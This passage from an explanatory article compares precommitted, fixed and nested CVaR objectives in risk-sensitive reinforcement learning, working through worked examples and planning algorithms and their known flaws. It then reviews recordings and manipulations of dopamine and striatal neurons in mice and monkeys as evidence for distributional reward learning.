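An agent is *time-consistent* if it later makes the choices that its earlier plan assumed. Inconsistency is a defect of planning, but it need not make an agent more dangerous. The fixed agent is inconsistent, and departing from its plan lowers its average return from 1.87 to 1.80 but also removes a 1 per cent chance of losing 2. If that loss stands for an injury, the fixed agent avoids an injury that the precommitted agent, which is consistent, sometimes suffers.

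Authors use "time-consistent" in two senses. Gagne and Dayan call the precommitted form time-consistent because the agent sticks to its plan. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, call the same objective time-inconsistent because the best action in a state can depend on how the agent got there. For instance, an agent that started at B with α = 0.1 would take the safe option. A stricter definition requires both choices and evaluations to agree from one step to the next. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a proof that only risk measures built by nesting meet this definition.

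Nesting can make an agent too timid, as Gagne and Dayan show by adding a remote danger to the same problem. Either action at B now has a 10 per cent chance of leading to state D, D has a 10 per cent chance of leading to state E, and E has a 10 per cent chance of a loss of 5. This barely affects the fixed agent, which on reaching B values the safe action at −0.05 instead of 0. The nested agent values E at −5, because the 10 per cent chance of that loss fills the worst tenth of outcomes. For the same reason, it also values D, B and going right at A at −5. It therefore goes left, accepting a certain loss of 4 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 5.

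### The lava pit

A larger example, a small grid, lets all three forms differ at once. The agent starts in the top left corner and can move left or right. Leaving by the right edge, the goal, pays 3, and leaving by the left edge, which amounts to quitting, costs 2. Any move may also knock the agent down a row, and a fall off the bottom into lava costs 15. Moves to the right are twice as likely to go wrong as moves to the left. Gagne and Dayan computed a policy for each form at α = 0.18:

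| Form | In the top row | After slipping to a lower row |
|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | Heads for the goal | Still heads for the goal, even beside the lava |
| Fixed | Heads for the goal | Turns back and tries to quit |
| Nested | Quits at once | Tries to quit |

The precommitted agent persists in the bottom row because, judged from the original start, slipping that far already belongs to the worst 18 per cent of outcomes, and among those outcomes pressing on gives the better average. If it had started in the bottom row with α = 0.18, it would have tried to quit. At higher or lower values of α the three agents behave more alike, either all pursuing the goal or all quitting. An experimenter who wanted to know which form people use would therefore have to choose the stakes carefully.

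The level α can also fall. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, simulated a different grid, with lava along the bottom row between the start and the goal. The nested agent climbed straight to the top before crossing. The precommitted agent took a riskier route at first, then kept further from the lava as it neared the goal. This is the reverse of the house money effect, in which gamblers who have just won tend to take more risks. Each time the precommitted agent survives a danger, some of the bad outcomes in its worst α are ruled out, and those that remain make up a smaller share of what can still happen. The fixed agent did not change in this way late in the journey, and it was less cautious than the nested agent throughout.

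### How pessimism compounds

In a chain of favourable gambles, nested CVaR can turn a good prospect into a bad one. Gagne and Dayan consider four stages, each paying +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. The average total is 3.2. At α = 0.15, a single stage has a CVaR of

$$\frac{0.1 \times (-1) + 0.05 \times 1}{0.15} = -\tfrac{1}{3}$$

The stages are independent, so nesting adds up their CVaRs and values all four at −1.33. The CVaR of the total is 1.25, because several losses in one run are rare and gains from the other stages offset a single loss. Adding stages raises the chain's value for a fixed agent and lowers it for a nested one. The nested value is negative for every α below 0.2.

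Gagne and Dayan therefore predict that if some people are extremely risk-averse because they break a prospect into many steps and judge each step pessimistically, encouraging them to consider the prospect as a whole should make them less risk-averse.

Losses can also compound by multiplication. Suppose a reward of 1 lies *t* steps ahead, and at each step the agent dies with probability 1 − γ and gets nothing. A risk-neutral agent values the reward at γᵗ, the chance of surviving to collect it, so a constant hazard has the same effect as discounting. A nested agent one step before a state worth *V* faces 0 with probability 1 − γ and *V* otherwise. If α is larger than 1 − γ, the worst fraction α consists of all the deaths plus enough survivals to make up the difference:

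$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{(1-\gamma)\times 0 + \big(\alpha-(1-\gamma)\big)V}{\alpha} = \left(1-\frac{1-\gamma}{\alpha}\right)V$$

The same factor applies at every step, so the nested agent discounts at a constant rate

$$\gamma' = 1-\frac{1-\gamma}{\alpha}$$

With γ = 0.95 and α = 0.1, γ′ is 1 − 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, so the agent treats a 5 per cent risk of dying at each step as a 50 per cent risk. Ten steps from the reward, it values the reward at about 0.001 of its full value, although its chance of collecting it is 0.6. To an observer, this agent would look extremely impatient. If α is 1 − γ or less, the agent gives the reward no value.

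It would be natural to conclude that nesting is always the most pessimistic of the three forms. This same example shows that it isn't. The precommitted value follows directly from the chance of dying somewhere along the way:

| Steps to the reward | Chance of survival | Nested CVaR at α = 0.1 | Precommitted CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.125 | 0 |
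| 10 | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0 |

A death at any step destroys the whole return, so the chances of dying at each step add up in the same tail. Over three steps they total 14 per cent, so every outcome in the worst tenth is a death. In the chain of +1 and −1 gambles, by contrast, later wins can make up for earlier losses, and only the precommitted form accounts for this. Lim and Malik likewise warn that nested CVaR is too conservative in some problems and too optimistic in others. A designer who chooses nested CVaR to be cautious with a robot that a single accident would destroy could get less caution than the nominal α suggests.

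The precommitted agent's discount rate changes over time. Gagne and Dayan calculate that an agent starting three steps away with α = 0.3 lowers α to 0.26 and then 0.22 as it survives, which gives successive discount factors of 0.83, 0.80 and 0.77. The agent can foresee all these changes at the start, so it remains consistent.

### Unequal learning rates are a nested measure

The formula for nesting works with any one-step measure in place of CVaR, including an expectile. This matters for the learning rule with unequal rates for positive and negative errors. In a task with several steps, the value settles at the expectile of the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, s′:

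$$V(s) = e_\tau\big[r + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

Here e_τ is the τ-expectile. V(s′) is itself an expectile of what follows s′, so the learner takes an expectile of expectiles. Learning a state's value from the next state's estimated value is called *bootstrapping*, and here it carries the pessimism in each state's estimate back to the state before it.

Suppose the two even gambles between 0 and 1 from the earlier example come one after the other, with τ = 0.3 and no discounting. The second is worth 0.3, so before the first the learner faces 0.3 or 1.3 with equal chance, which has an expectile of 0.6. This bootstrapped value equals the sum of the two gambles' separate expectiles. The expectile of their total payoff is 0.75, and the mean is 1. The gap widens with ten gambles, where the bootstrapped value is 3, the expectile of the total is 4.45 and the mean is 5.

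If the brain trains a single value in this way, that value's pessimism about an outcome depends on both how asymmetric the learning is and how many steps with uncertain results lead up to the outcome. A distributional critic can avoid this build-up by passing the whole distribution back from each state to the one before and applying pessimism only at the readout. If each channel instead learned only from its own value in the next state, every channel except the one at τ = 0.5 would build up its own bias from step to step.

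### Planning backwards with a moving target

*Dynamic programming* can maximise the average return by working backwards from the end, choosing the best action in each state before considering earlier ones. It relies on the best action in a state being the same however the agent got there. This holds for nested CVaR but not for precommitted CVaR, as we saw in state B. The usual remedy is to add to the state a variable that records the relevant information about the past.

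Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 that a record of the reward so far is enough. Their approach starts from another way of writing CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_b \left\{ b - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(b-R)^+\big] \right\}$$

The number *b* acts as a target, and (b − R)⁺ is the amount by which the return falls short of it. For any given target, the agent only has to minimise its average shortfall, and dynamic programming can do that. After each reward the target changes to

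$$b' = \frac{b-r}{\gamma}$$

which is the amount still needed. The agent bases its action on the state and the current target, and a separate search finds the best initial target.

In the two-state problem the agent receives nothing before the end, so the target doesn't change. With b = 1, the safe option at B always falls short by 1, while the gamble falls short by 3 with probability 0.1, an average of 0.3. The agent therefore gambles. It reaches the gamble only a tenth of the time, so the average shortfall from the start is 0.03, and the formula gives 1 − 0.03/0.1 = 0.7. With b = 0, the safe option never falls short, so the agent takes it and the score is 0. Whether the agent gambles therefore depends on the initial target.

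That target can be hard to find. Lim and Malik describe a procedure that alternates between finding the best policy for a target and resetting the target to the α-quantile of that policy's return. If it starts here at b = 0, it picks the safe option. The lowest value that qualifies as the 0.1-quantile of the resulting return is again 0, so the procedure stays there and misses the better plan. Trying many targets on a grid avoids this problem. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues prove that a grid search with spacing ε, combined with a policy whose average shortfall is within ε of the best, gets within 4ε of the best possible CVaR.

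### The risk-level shortcut and its failure

The moving target can take any value on an unbounded scale, which makes exact computation expensive. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, tracked the risk level instead, which always lies between 0 and 1. They built on a result by Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler that splits the CVaR of a fixed policy into the CVaRs of the possible next states:

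$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R \mid s) = \min_{\xi} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,\xi(s')\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\xi(s')}(R \mid s')$$

The multipliers ξ reweight the probabilities of the next states to make the average as bad as possible. Each multiplier lies between 0 and 1/α, and the new probabilities must sum to 1. The risk level at the next state s′ is then αξ(s′). In the two-state problem, ξ is 10 for B and 0 for the other outcome, so the risk level at B is 0.1 × 10 = 1, as before.

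Chow and colleagues searched for the best policy by working backwards, choosing the best action for each combination of state and risk level. They interpolated between a limited set of risk levels and tested the method on path planning in grids with thousands of states. They claimed the method found optimal policies for all risk levels in one run, and many later algorithms relied on that claim. The paper also connected CVaR with protection against errors in the model.

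The claim was wrong. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, refuted it with a problem that has a single decision and α = 0.5. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal chance. State 2 always pays 10. In state 1, the agent can take a sure 0 or a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. Choosing the sure 0 gives an overall CVaR of 0. Choosing the gamble gives

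$$\frac{0.2 \times (-50) + 0.3 \times 10}{0.5} = -14$$

The best possible score is 0, and the decomposition reports 4.

The error comes from the order of the choices, so a finer set of risk levels doesn't remove it. The imaginary opponent behind CVaR changes the probabilities after seeing the agent's policy, but the decomposition lets the agent pick its action after the opponent has moved. If the opponent puts most of the weight on state 1, the risk level there is close to 1 and the agent gambles, since the gamble has a mean of 40. If the opponent puts little weight on state 1, the risk level is low and the agent takes the sure 0. The opponent's best weighting is between these extremes and leaves the agent with 4. A real agent must commit to one action in state 1, and no action achieves 4. The two actions look equally good at that weighting, so an agent that broke the tie in favour of the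 gamble would be assigned a value of 4 when its true score was −14.

Hau and colleagues note that the decomposition remains correct for evaluating a policy that doesn't depend on the risk level, and that methods based on a running total of reward avoid the problem. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, prove that the value the method assigns to a risk-dependent policy is never below that policy's true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. They also construct a problem in which no single policy on this enlarged state is optimal for every starting risk level, and advise training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

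Gagne and Dayan calculated the precommitted policy in the lava grid using a method based on that of Chow and colleagues, with 21 risk levels. The policy may be the best one, but the method doesn't guarantee it. The two-state example is small enough to check by hand, so it doesn't depend on the method.

### Greedy choices from a learned distribution

With a distributional critic, an agent can simply take the action whose stored distribution has the best CVaR. This is the fixed form of CVaR, and several well-known algorithms use it both to choose the agent's actions and to set the next action assumed in the critic's updates. Lim and Malik prove that in general this method converges to neither the nested optimum nor the precommitted one.

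In one of their counterexamples, an agent gets 1 straight away with probability 1 − p and otherwise reaches a second state. There it can take a tiny sure reward or a gamble that pays 1 with probability 1 − p and otherwise nothing. Let p = 0.2, α = 0.1 and the sure reward be 0.01. In the second state, the worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes are all zeros, so the greedy agent takes the 0.01. Measured from the start, this policy has a CVaR of 0.01. If the agent always gambled, it would end with nothing only 4 per cent of the time, and its CVaR would be 0.06/0.1 = 0.6. Always gambling is the better policy and requires no memory, but the greedy method does not find it. An agent using nested CVaR would also take the 0.01 here, but in another of their counterexamples the two methods lead to different actions.

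Similarly, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* that existing methods of this kind can't guarantee an optimal policy, or even an improvement in the chosen risk measure. Even if an agent learns an accurate distribution for the policy it follows, the rule it uses to choose actions from that distribution can lead to the wrong policy.

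Lim and Malik keep the distributional critic but change how the agent uses it to choose actions. Their agent computes CVaR only at the start, sets a target equal to the α-quantile, and then picks the action with the smallest expected shortfall from the target, which is updated at each step. If the optimal policy is unique and needs no memory, an agent with the correct distribution for that policy will follow it. It is not known whether learning reaches that distribution from any starting point, but the method found better policies than the greedy method did on both synthetic and real data. For spectral risk measures, which generalise CVaR, *Beyond CVaR* (2025) uses the learned distributions to identify the risk measure that the optimal policy in effect applies at each later step.

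### Reward for closing the gap

Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, removed two practical drawbacks of Bäuerle and Ott's moving-target method. In the original method, the agent gets no feedback until the end, when it learns its shortfall. In a task without an end, an estimate of zero everywhere therefore satisfies the equations, and a learning program can settle on it and learn nothing unless its estimates start within a narrow class of functions.

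The new version gives the agent credit at each step for reducing its shortfall:

$$\tilde r = b^+ - (b-r)^+$$

If the target is 4 and the agent earns 3, it gets a credit of 3 and still needs 1. If it then earns another 3, it gets a credit of only 1, and any further earnings bring no credit. With a target of −10, the agent can incur penalties of up to 10 in total without losing credit, and every further penalty counts in full. Over a whole run, the discounted credits add up to the initial target (or zero, if the target is negative) minus the final shortfall. The best policy for each target is therefore unchanged. From any bounded starting estimate, each sweep of the calculation now multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the estimates converge on the right answer.

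In practice a program still has to divide the targets into a grid. Muni and colleagues prove that with a grid spacing of Δ, and rewards that are never positive, the resulting policy's CVaR is within

$$\frac{\gamma\,\Delta}{(1-\gamma)\,\alpha}$$

of the best possible. With γ = 0.95 and α = 0.1, that is 190 times the spacing. It is a worst-case bound, but it shows that long tasks and extreme caution require fine grids. One run covers every risk level, because each α simply has its own best initial target. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result of Godbout and Durand, which concerns policies that track the risk level.

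They tested the method on a simulated robot crossing terrain with craters. The robot received a penalty of 1 for each step and 10 for entering a crater, and it sometimes moved in an unintended direction. They computed policies for values of α from 0.01 to 1, using 5,000 target levels, and ran each policy 10,000 times. As α fell, the robot entered fewer craters and increasingly took a longer, safer route to the goal. At small α, its CVaR was better than that of a risk-neutral robot. A version that learned from experience, without knowing the probabilities in advance, closely matched the planned version except around α = 0.5 to 0.6, where the robot switched routes.

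Here pessimism reduced a harm that the experimenters counted separately from the return, and the robot still headed for its goal. However, the count was discounted, so craters entered later in the journey counted less. The task also left little room for excessive caution, because every step used fuel until the robot arrived and it could not quit early. Both versions store a separate number for every combination of state, target and action, which is feasible for a small grid but not for a robot that relies on camera images. Muni and colleagues leave combining them with neural networks to future work.

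## Recordings and manipulations of neurons in mice and monkeys

If a brain learns values through parallel channels, some optimistic and some pessimistic, a middling reward should lower the firing of some neurons and raise that of others, because it falls short of the optimistic predictions and exceeds the pessimistic ones. In a brain that learned only the mean, all the neurons would respond in the same direction, apart from noise. Researchers have looked for these differences in the dopamine neurons and striatum of mice and in the frontal cortex of monkeys.

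### Dopamine neurons in mice

The first evidence came in 2020, from dopamine neurons in the midbrain of mice that received water in seven different amounts, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres (μL). A neuron's *reversal point* is the amount that leaves its firing unchanged. The prediction error is zero there, so the reversal point indicates the value that the neuron's channel has learned. If the seven amounts were equally likely, their mean would be 5.6 μL, and a channel with τ = 0.2 would settle at about 2.7 μL and one with τ = 0.8 at about 9.9 μL. Receiving 5 μL would then raise firing in the first channel and lower it in the second. In one of the mice, 5 μL did raise the firing of some of the 16 recorded neurons and lower that of others.

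Louie (2022), in *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, lists four main findings from this work. The neurons differed in their reversal points and in the relative weights they gave to positive and negative errors. Neurons that responded more strongly to positive errors had higher reversal points, as the balance equation for expectiles requires. Finally, the researchers could reconstruct the reward distribution from the reversal points and asymmetries together.

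The third finding is the most informative, because random measurement error would scatter the reversal points but would not make them correlate with the asymmetries. The reconstruction is weaker evidence because it treats each neuron's reversal point and asymmetry as one expectile of the rewards, which assumes much of the theory it is meant to support.

A neuron's firing also does not fully determine what its targets learn. A dopamine neuron might respond twice as strongly to good surprises as to bad ones, yet its targets could correct for this and learn equally from both. The learned value would then settle at the mean outcome.

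### Anterior cingulate cortex in monkeys

Muller, Butler and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, looked for the same signs in macaques and tested whether neurons learn at unequal rates. In their first set of recordings, two monkeys chose between pairs of cues that signalled different probabilities of the same reward. The researchers recorded 213 neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, and analysed the 41 that signalled prediction errors.

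For a gamble that pays 1 with probability *p*, the formula given earlier predicts that a channel with τ = 0.3 learns values of 0.16, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.79 when *p* is 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A channel with τ = 0.7 learns 0.50, 0.70, 0.84 and 0.95. Values rise most steeply at high reward probabilities in the first channel and at low ones in the second, so each channel crosses its own average at a different point. If the values tracked the mean, they would lie on a straight line and every neuron would cross at the same point.

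The differences between neurons' crossing points were repeatable. Estimates from one half of the trials correlated with those from the other half (R = 0.44). Each probability had two different cues, and a neuron's crossing point for one set of cues predicted its crossing point for the other (R = 0.41), so the differences didn't come from a liking for particular images. The asymmetry of a neuron's response to the outcome also predicted its crossing point at the time of choice (R = 0.41), accounting for about 17 per cent of the variation between neurons. Some of the remaining variation must be noise, because the two halves of the data agreed imperfectly. Neurons nearer the front of the region tended to be more optimistic, so it could be possible to measure optimism in people using brain scans.

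A second set of recordings tested learning directly, using a task in which four cues changed in value every five to nine trials. Suppose a channel starts at 0 and receives a reward of 1 twice. With a learning rate of 0.8 for positive errors, its two errors are 1 and 0.2. With a rate of 0.2, they are 1 and 0.8. A neuron's learning rate can therefore be inferred from how quickly its error responses shrink, whatever their size. Muller and colleagues fitted four models to 94 of 240 cingulate neurons and tested them on held-out trials. The model with unequal learning rates and unequal response sizes predicted firing best, and the model with neither did worst. The learning asymmetry was fairly stable across halves of the data (R = 0.62) and correlated modestly with the asymmetry in response size (R of about 0.37).

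This fills the gap in the mouse evidence, but the finding is correlational and limited to cortex. Muller and colleagues found little sign of distributional coding in the other regions they examined, possibly because fewer neurons there signalled prediction errors. The first task also could not reveal the monkeys' attitude to risk, because the reward was always the same and the more probable option was therefore better whatever their attitude. They chose that option 98 per cent of the time.

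### A code for spread that licking did not show

Lowet and colleagues ran the most extensive test so far, in the mouse striatum, and published it in *Nature* in 2025. The figures here come from the January 2024 preprint.

Thirsty mice smelled an odour for one second, waited two seconds and then received water or nothing. Two odours were followed by no water, two by 4 μL every time, and two by 2 or 6 μL with equal chance. The two rewarded distributions match the two levers in the earlier example, but here the mice had no choice, because each trial presented a single odour that they could not decline. Using two odours for each distribution let the researchers distinguish a response to spread from a response to a particular smell.

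In the second before the water was due, mice licked much more after the rewarded odours than after the unrewarded ones, but equally after the fixed and variable odours. A classifier that also used pupil size, whisking, running and video of the face could barely distinguish fixed from variable trials, if at all (p = 0.053 against chance). This makes the neural recordings easier to interpret, because if the mice had preferred one kind of odour, a difference in striatal activity could have reflected only that preference.

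The study's most important limitation for the question of risk is that the mice's brains carried information about the spread of outcomes, but their licking showed no preference based on it. Equal licking doesn't prove that the mice were indifferent to risk, since a mouse might lick equally for two options and still consistently choose one. But nothing in the experiment links the neural code to caution or boldness.

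Lowet and colleagues recorded 13,997 neurons in 12 mice over 71 sessions, using Neuropixels, thin probes with hundreds of recording sites. Nine of the mice had a dopamine lesion on one side of the brain, and the main analysis used only their intact side. The largest difference in average activity was between rewarded and unrewarded odours, which accounted for about 73 per cent of the variation across odours. The next largest was between odours that predicted fixed and variable rewards, at about 10 per cent.

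The researchers trained a decoder to distinguish an odour that predicted a fixed reward from one that predicted a variable reward, then tested it on the other two odours. It performed above chance, so the striatum represented variable reward in a similar way whichever odour predicted it. A neural network could also recover the full distribution of reward amounts from the recorded activity, including for odours left out of its training.

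The results from single neurons were less clear. Some neurons consistently fired more for both variable odours and others for both fixed ones, but fewer neurons tracked variance in their firing than would be expected by chance, given how neurons responded to individual odours. The evidence therefore comes from patterns across many neurons. When Lowet and colleagues instead ranked neurons by how much they contributed to several decoders, 11 per cent passed a threshold that 2.5 per cent passed in shuffled data. The code was strongest in the lateral shell of the nucleus accumbens, an area low in the striatum.

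### Upper and lower tails

Most striatal neurons are one of two types. D1 neurons form the direct pathway, which promotes actions, and D2 neurons form the indirect pathway, which suppresses them. Bursts of dopamine mainly strengthen inputs to D1 neurons, while dips mainly strengthen inputs to D2 neurons.

Lowet and colleagues built these facts into a model called reflected expectile distributional reinforcement learning, or REDRL. The D1 neurons hold the optimistic channels, and their firing rises with the value they have learned. The D2 neurons hold the pessimistic channels, and their firing *falls* as that value rises. In the preprint's illustration, D1 neurons weight positive errors by 3 and negative errors by 0.75, and D2 neurons do the reverse. Given a dopamine signal that is itself balanced, a D1 neuron then has τ = 3/3.75 = 0.8 and a D2 neuron has τ = 0.2. With one neuron of each type,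 and D2 firing set at 6 minus the learned value, the model gives:

| Odour | Value in D1 channel | Value in D2 channel | D1 firing | D2 firing | Average of the two values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Fixed 4 μL | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Variable 2 or 6 μL | 5.2 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 4 |

The table implies that both types of neuron should fire more for variable odours than for fixed ones, although the mean reward is the same. The Neuropixels recordings showed this small increase in average firing. The table also implies that, in D1 neurons, the response to variable odours should differ more from the response to no reward than the response to fixed odours does (5.2 against 4). In D2 neurons, it should differ less (2.8 against 4). A model in which D2 neurons were D1 neurons in reverse would not produce this difference between D1 and D2 neurons.

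To test the last two predictions, Lowet and colleagues had to distinguish D1 from D2 neurons. They used mice in which only one of the two types carried a protein that glows when the cell is active, and watched the cells through a small lens implanted in the accumbens. They recorded 945 D1 neurons in four mice and 1,106 D2 neurons in another four. Along the main axis of population activity, responses to the variable odours were further from responses to the unrewarded ones in D1 neurons and closer in D2 neurons, as predicted. The researchers recorded too few neurons per mouse to test each animal separately, so they pooled cells across mice. This makes the result less secure than one might expect from a total of about 2,000 neurons.

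Independent recordings from another part of the striatum also showed opposite responses to reward itself. Shin, Kim and Jung (2018), in *Differential coding of reward and movement information*, found that D1 neurons tended to fire more, and D2 neurons less, as the value of the reward rose.

REDRL implies that D1 neurons learn associations with reward faster, and that D2 neurons may matter more later, when an animal has to refine or unlearn an association. Daw, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning dynamically regulates stimulus discrimination of ventral striatal D1 receptor expressing neurons*, recorded both types while mice learned to distinguish a rewarded cue from an unrewarded one within a single session. D1 neurons became more selective in step with the mice's behaviour. D2 neurons changed only modestly, and the changes didn't track behaviour. These results fit the prediction about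 D1 neurons but don't support a leading role for D2 neurons in telling cues apart, at least this early in learning.

### Removing dopamine

If the striatum learns about spread from dopamine errors, removing dopamine before training should prevent the code from forming. Lowet and colleagues injected a toxin that kills dopamine neurons into the lower striatum on one side of the brain, let the mice recover and trained them on the same odours. In five mice, they compared 2,596 neurons on the lesioned side with 2,283 on the intact side.

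Rewarded and unrewarded odours were equally well separated on both sides (p = 0.68), but fixed and variable odours were less well separated on the lesioned side by each of three measures. A decoder for all six odours also made more mistakes on the lesioned side, mainly by confusing fixed odours with variable ones.

The lesion disturbed the coding of variance but not of the mean, which is surprising if dopamine drives learning of both. Lowet and colleagues suggest that some dopamine neurons survived, or that information about the mean reached the lesioned side from the intact side through the cortex. More radically, they also suggest that the brain can learn the mean without dopamine.

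Alternatively, moderate damage of any kind could have hidden the variance signal while leaving the other detectable, because the variance signal was much weaker to begin with. The specific confusion between fixed and variable odours is some evidence against this explanation, but those odours were also the hardest to tell apart by value. The lesions show that dopamine contributes to the code, but not that it does so through separate errors for optimistic and pessimistic channels.

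### Switching D1 and D2 neurons on and off

In the last experiment, Lowet and colleagues used light to excite or inhibit D1 or D2 neurons during the two-second wait, and measured licking in the final second of the wait. Twelve mice carried a light-sensitive protein that excites neurons and 13 carried one that inhibits them. Each distribution had one odour. The variable reward was now 0 or 8 μL, because the model predicted that a wider spread would make the effects easier to see.

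To predict licking, the researchers took the plain average of all the value predictors, optimistic and pessimistic. They simulated inhibition by setting the chosen neurons' activity to 0 and excitation by setting it to 8. The two-channel version shows why this could reveal a code for spread that ordinary licking hides. For the variable odour, the D1 channel now holds 6.4 and the D2 channel 1.6, which average 4, the same as for the fixed odour. The effect of the light on the D1 channel depends on what the D2 channel holds:

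| Odour | No light | D1 neurons inhibited | D1 neurons excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Fixed 4 μL | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Variable 0 or 8 μL | 4 | 0.8 | 4.8 |

Inhibition should therefore reduce licking most for the variable odour, and excitation should increase it most for the unrewarded one. The full ten-channel model matched the overall pattern of changes in licking better than most alternatives, and a version with quantiles instead of expectiles matched it about as well. Lowet and colleagues also considered whether increases were limited because the mice were already licking as fast as they could after rewarded odours. This can't explain all the results, because inhibiting D2 neurons increased licking more for rewarded odours than for the unrewarded one.

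The comparison of models is less decisive than one might expect from the number of mice, because it used changes in licking averaged across animals. With three odours and two types of neuron, each model was fitted to only a handful of values. D1 and D2 neurons also influence movement directly, so some of the changes in licking may reflect that influence.

How the brain reads out a distribution matters more for risk than how it stores one. Lowet and colleagues predicted licking from the mean of the encoded distribution for every code they compared, so their experiment tested different ways of storing a distribution but didn't test a pessimistic readout against a neutral one. The mean is risk-neutral for symmetric rewards like these, which agrees with the equal licking on ordinary trials. Lowet and colleagues suggest that risky choice might instead depend mainly on one tail of the distribution,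 and so on one type of neuron, but they leave open how the brain turns a distribution into a single choice.

### Curved responses to reward

Diverse reversal points need not come from unequal learning rates. Louie gives every channel a single learning rate but lets it respond to reward along an S-shaped curve:

$$U(R) = \frac{R^n}{\sigma^n + R^n}$$

The response rises slowly at first, then steeply, and levels off when the reward *R* is well above σ. Such curves describe many neurons in the visual system, where *n* is typically about 2. The learner averages *U*.

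For example, a learner with *n* = 2 might choose between a sure 20 and an even chance of 0 or 40. If σ = 20, it values the sure option at 0.5 and the gamble at 0.4, so it avoids risk. If σ = 60, the values are 0.10 and 0.15, so it seeks risk. When Louie fitted the usual model with two learning rates to choices simulated in this way, the model fit well but wrongly indicated that the rates were unequal. Choices alone are therefore weaker evidence of biased learning.

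Louie then simulated channels with different values of σ, using the same seven reward sizes as the mouse experiment. The channels' reversal points and asymmetries varied and were correlated with each other. From 40 such channels, Louie could also recover the distribution of rewards in four other simulated settings, including two with lopsided distributions and one with several peaks. The model thus reproduces all four findings from dopamine neurons. It does not need separate learning rates, but Louie still presents it as a mechanism for distributional learning because the channels together carry the whole distribution.

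The monkey data are harder to explain with the model. When the reward has a single size, only two points on the curve matter, no reward and the reward. Each channel then learns a value exactly proportional to the probability of reward, so all the channels should cross their averages at the same cue, but Muller and colleagues found that they don't. Louie's account could still fit these data with the extra assumption that neurons convert value into firing along different curves.

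An experiment with mice could distinguish the two explanations by varying the size of the rewards. An expectile channel keeps the same τ for small and large rewards. A curved channel with σ = 40 values an even chance of 0 or 20 above a sure 10, but an even chance of 60 or 100 below a sure 80. If the channels are curved, the same neuron should therefore be optimistic about small rewards and pessimistic about large ones.

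### Two totals instead of many channels

The striatum could also learn about spread without a family of channels. In *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia*, one D1 total grows with positive errors and one D2 total grows with negative errors, while both slowly decay. This is the shared-error scheme described earlier. The difference between the totals estimates the mean reward, and their sum reflects the spread. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.01 per trial, the settings in Lowet and colleagues' simulations, the totals settle near these levels:

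| Odour | D1 | D2 | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed 4 μL | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Variable 2 or 6 μL | 11.8 | 8.2 | 3.6 | 20 |

The scheme is simple, but it predicts that D2 neurons respond no more to an unrewarded odour than to one paired with a fixed reward. In the imaging experiment, many D2 neurons responded most to the unrewarded odours, as REDRL predicts. Of the codes that Lowet and colleagues compared with their Neuropixels recordings, only REDRL and its quantile version predicted all the main patterns.

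The theory of efficient coding offers a more sceptical explanation of the varied reversal points. Neurons have a limited range of firing rates, so a population can represent rewards more precisely if each neuron is most sensitive to a different part of the reward range. This variation would be useful even if the brain never represented a probability. Lowet and colleagues acknowledge that, according to some accounts of the dopamine data, the brain may not have a probabilistic code for value at all.

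All six odours occurred in the same recording sessions, so any general tuning to the range of rewards was the same for each. Activity in the striatum still differed between odours with fixed rewards and odours with variable rewards before the water came, so the animals must have learned something about each odour's outcomes. The brain may still hold this information without using it as a probability distribution.

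### Differences between regions

Some of the diversity among dopamine neurons may reflect where they send their signals. *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* (Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) reports, from recordings of individually labelled neurons, that information about reward and the animal's behaviour was unevenly spread across populations. If a sample mixes populations with different functions, part of its diversity may be unrelated to optimism.

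*Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons in three regions* (Tsutsui-Kimura, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2020) measured the activity of dopamine fibres in the lower, inner and outer striatum of 22 mice. The signals were similar in all three regions and followed the prediction error through each stage of the task. But in the outer region, responses to water were shifted upwards and smaller-than-expected rewards did not produce a dip, which would bias learning there towards positive outcomes. The method pools signals from many fibres, so it can detect a regional bias but cannot distinguish channels within a region.

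Kato and Morita propose that neighbouring parts of the accumbens use different algorithms. Dopamine responds abruptly to a cue in the lateral shell, where Lowet and colleagues found the strongest code for spread, but rises gradually towards the reward in the medial shell. Kato and Morita reproduce the first pattern with separate errors for D1 and D2 values and no forgetting, and the second with a shared error and some forgetting. The algorithm with separate errors also distinguishes fixed from variable rewards better in their simulations. The proposal would explain both sets of observations, but Kato and Morita note that the comparison of coding strength relies on a single mouse for the medial shell.

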